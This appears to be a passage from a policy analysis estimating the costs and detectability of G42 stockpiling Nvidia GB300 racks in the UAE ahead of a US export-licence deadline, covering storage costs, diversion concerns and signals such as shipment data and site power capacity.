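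On that assumption, storing the 3,889 racks for the last 800 megawatts would waste about $3.1 billion a year, and the racks would be growing obsolete as Nvidia released newer products. A smaller reserve makes much more sense. Storing enough racks for 100 megawatts for six months would cost about $194 million, which G42 might accept as insurance against a slow license.

BIS might see a stockpile of idle chips as a diversion risk, or as an attempt to avoid the review that the deadline was meant to prompt. If G42 expects BIS to renew its approval, a large stockpile would be expensive and could make renewal less likely.

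A jump in server shipments to the UAE in early 2027 would not by itself prove stockpiling, because the first 200 megawatts need chips at about the same time and Microsoft and other American companies also import servers. Taiwan's monthly export statistics could show the jump but not who received the servers.

Comparing G42's chip deliveries with the power available at its sites could help show whether it is stockpiling. A 200-megawatt site can run about 70,000 GB300 processors, or 101,000 at most. If G42 had received 150,000 and had no other powered space, at least 49,000 would have to be in storage. Purchase contracts with delivery dates just before 6 April, large prepayments and new warehouse leases would also suggest stockpiling. G42's planned system for tracking each regulated chip could show which ones were idle, but the public would see this only if G42 or the US government released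 the data.
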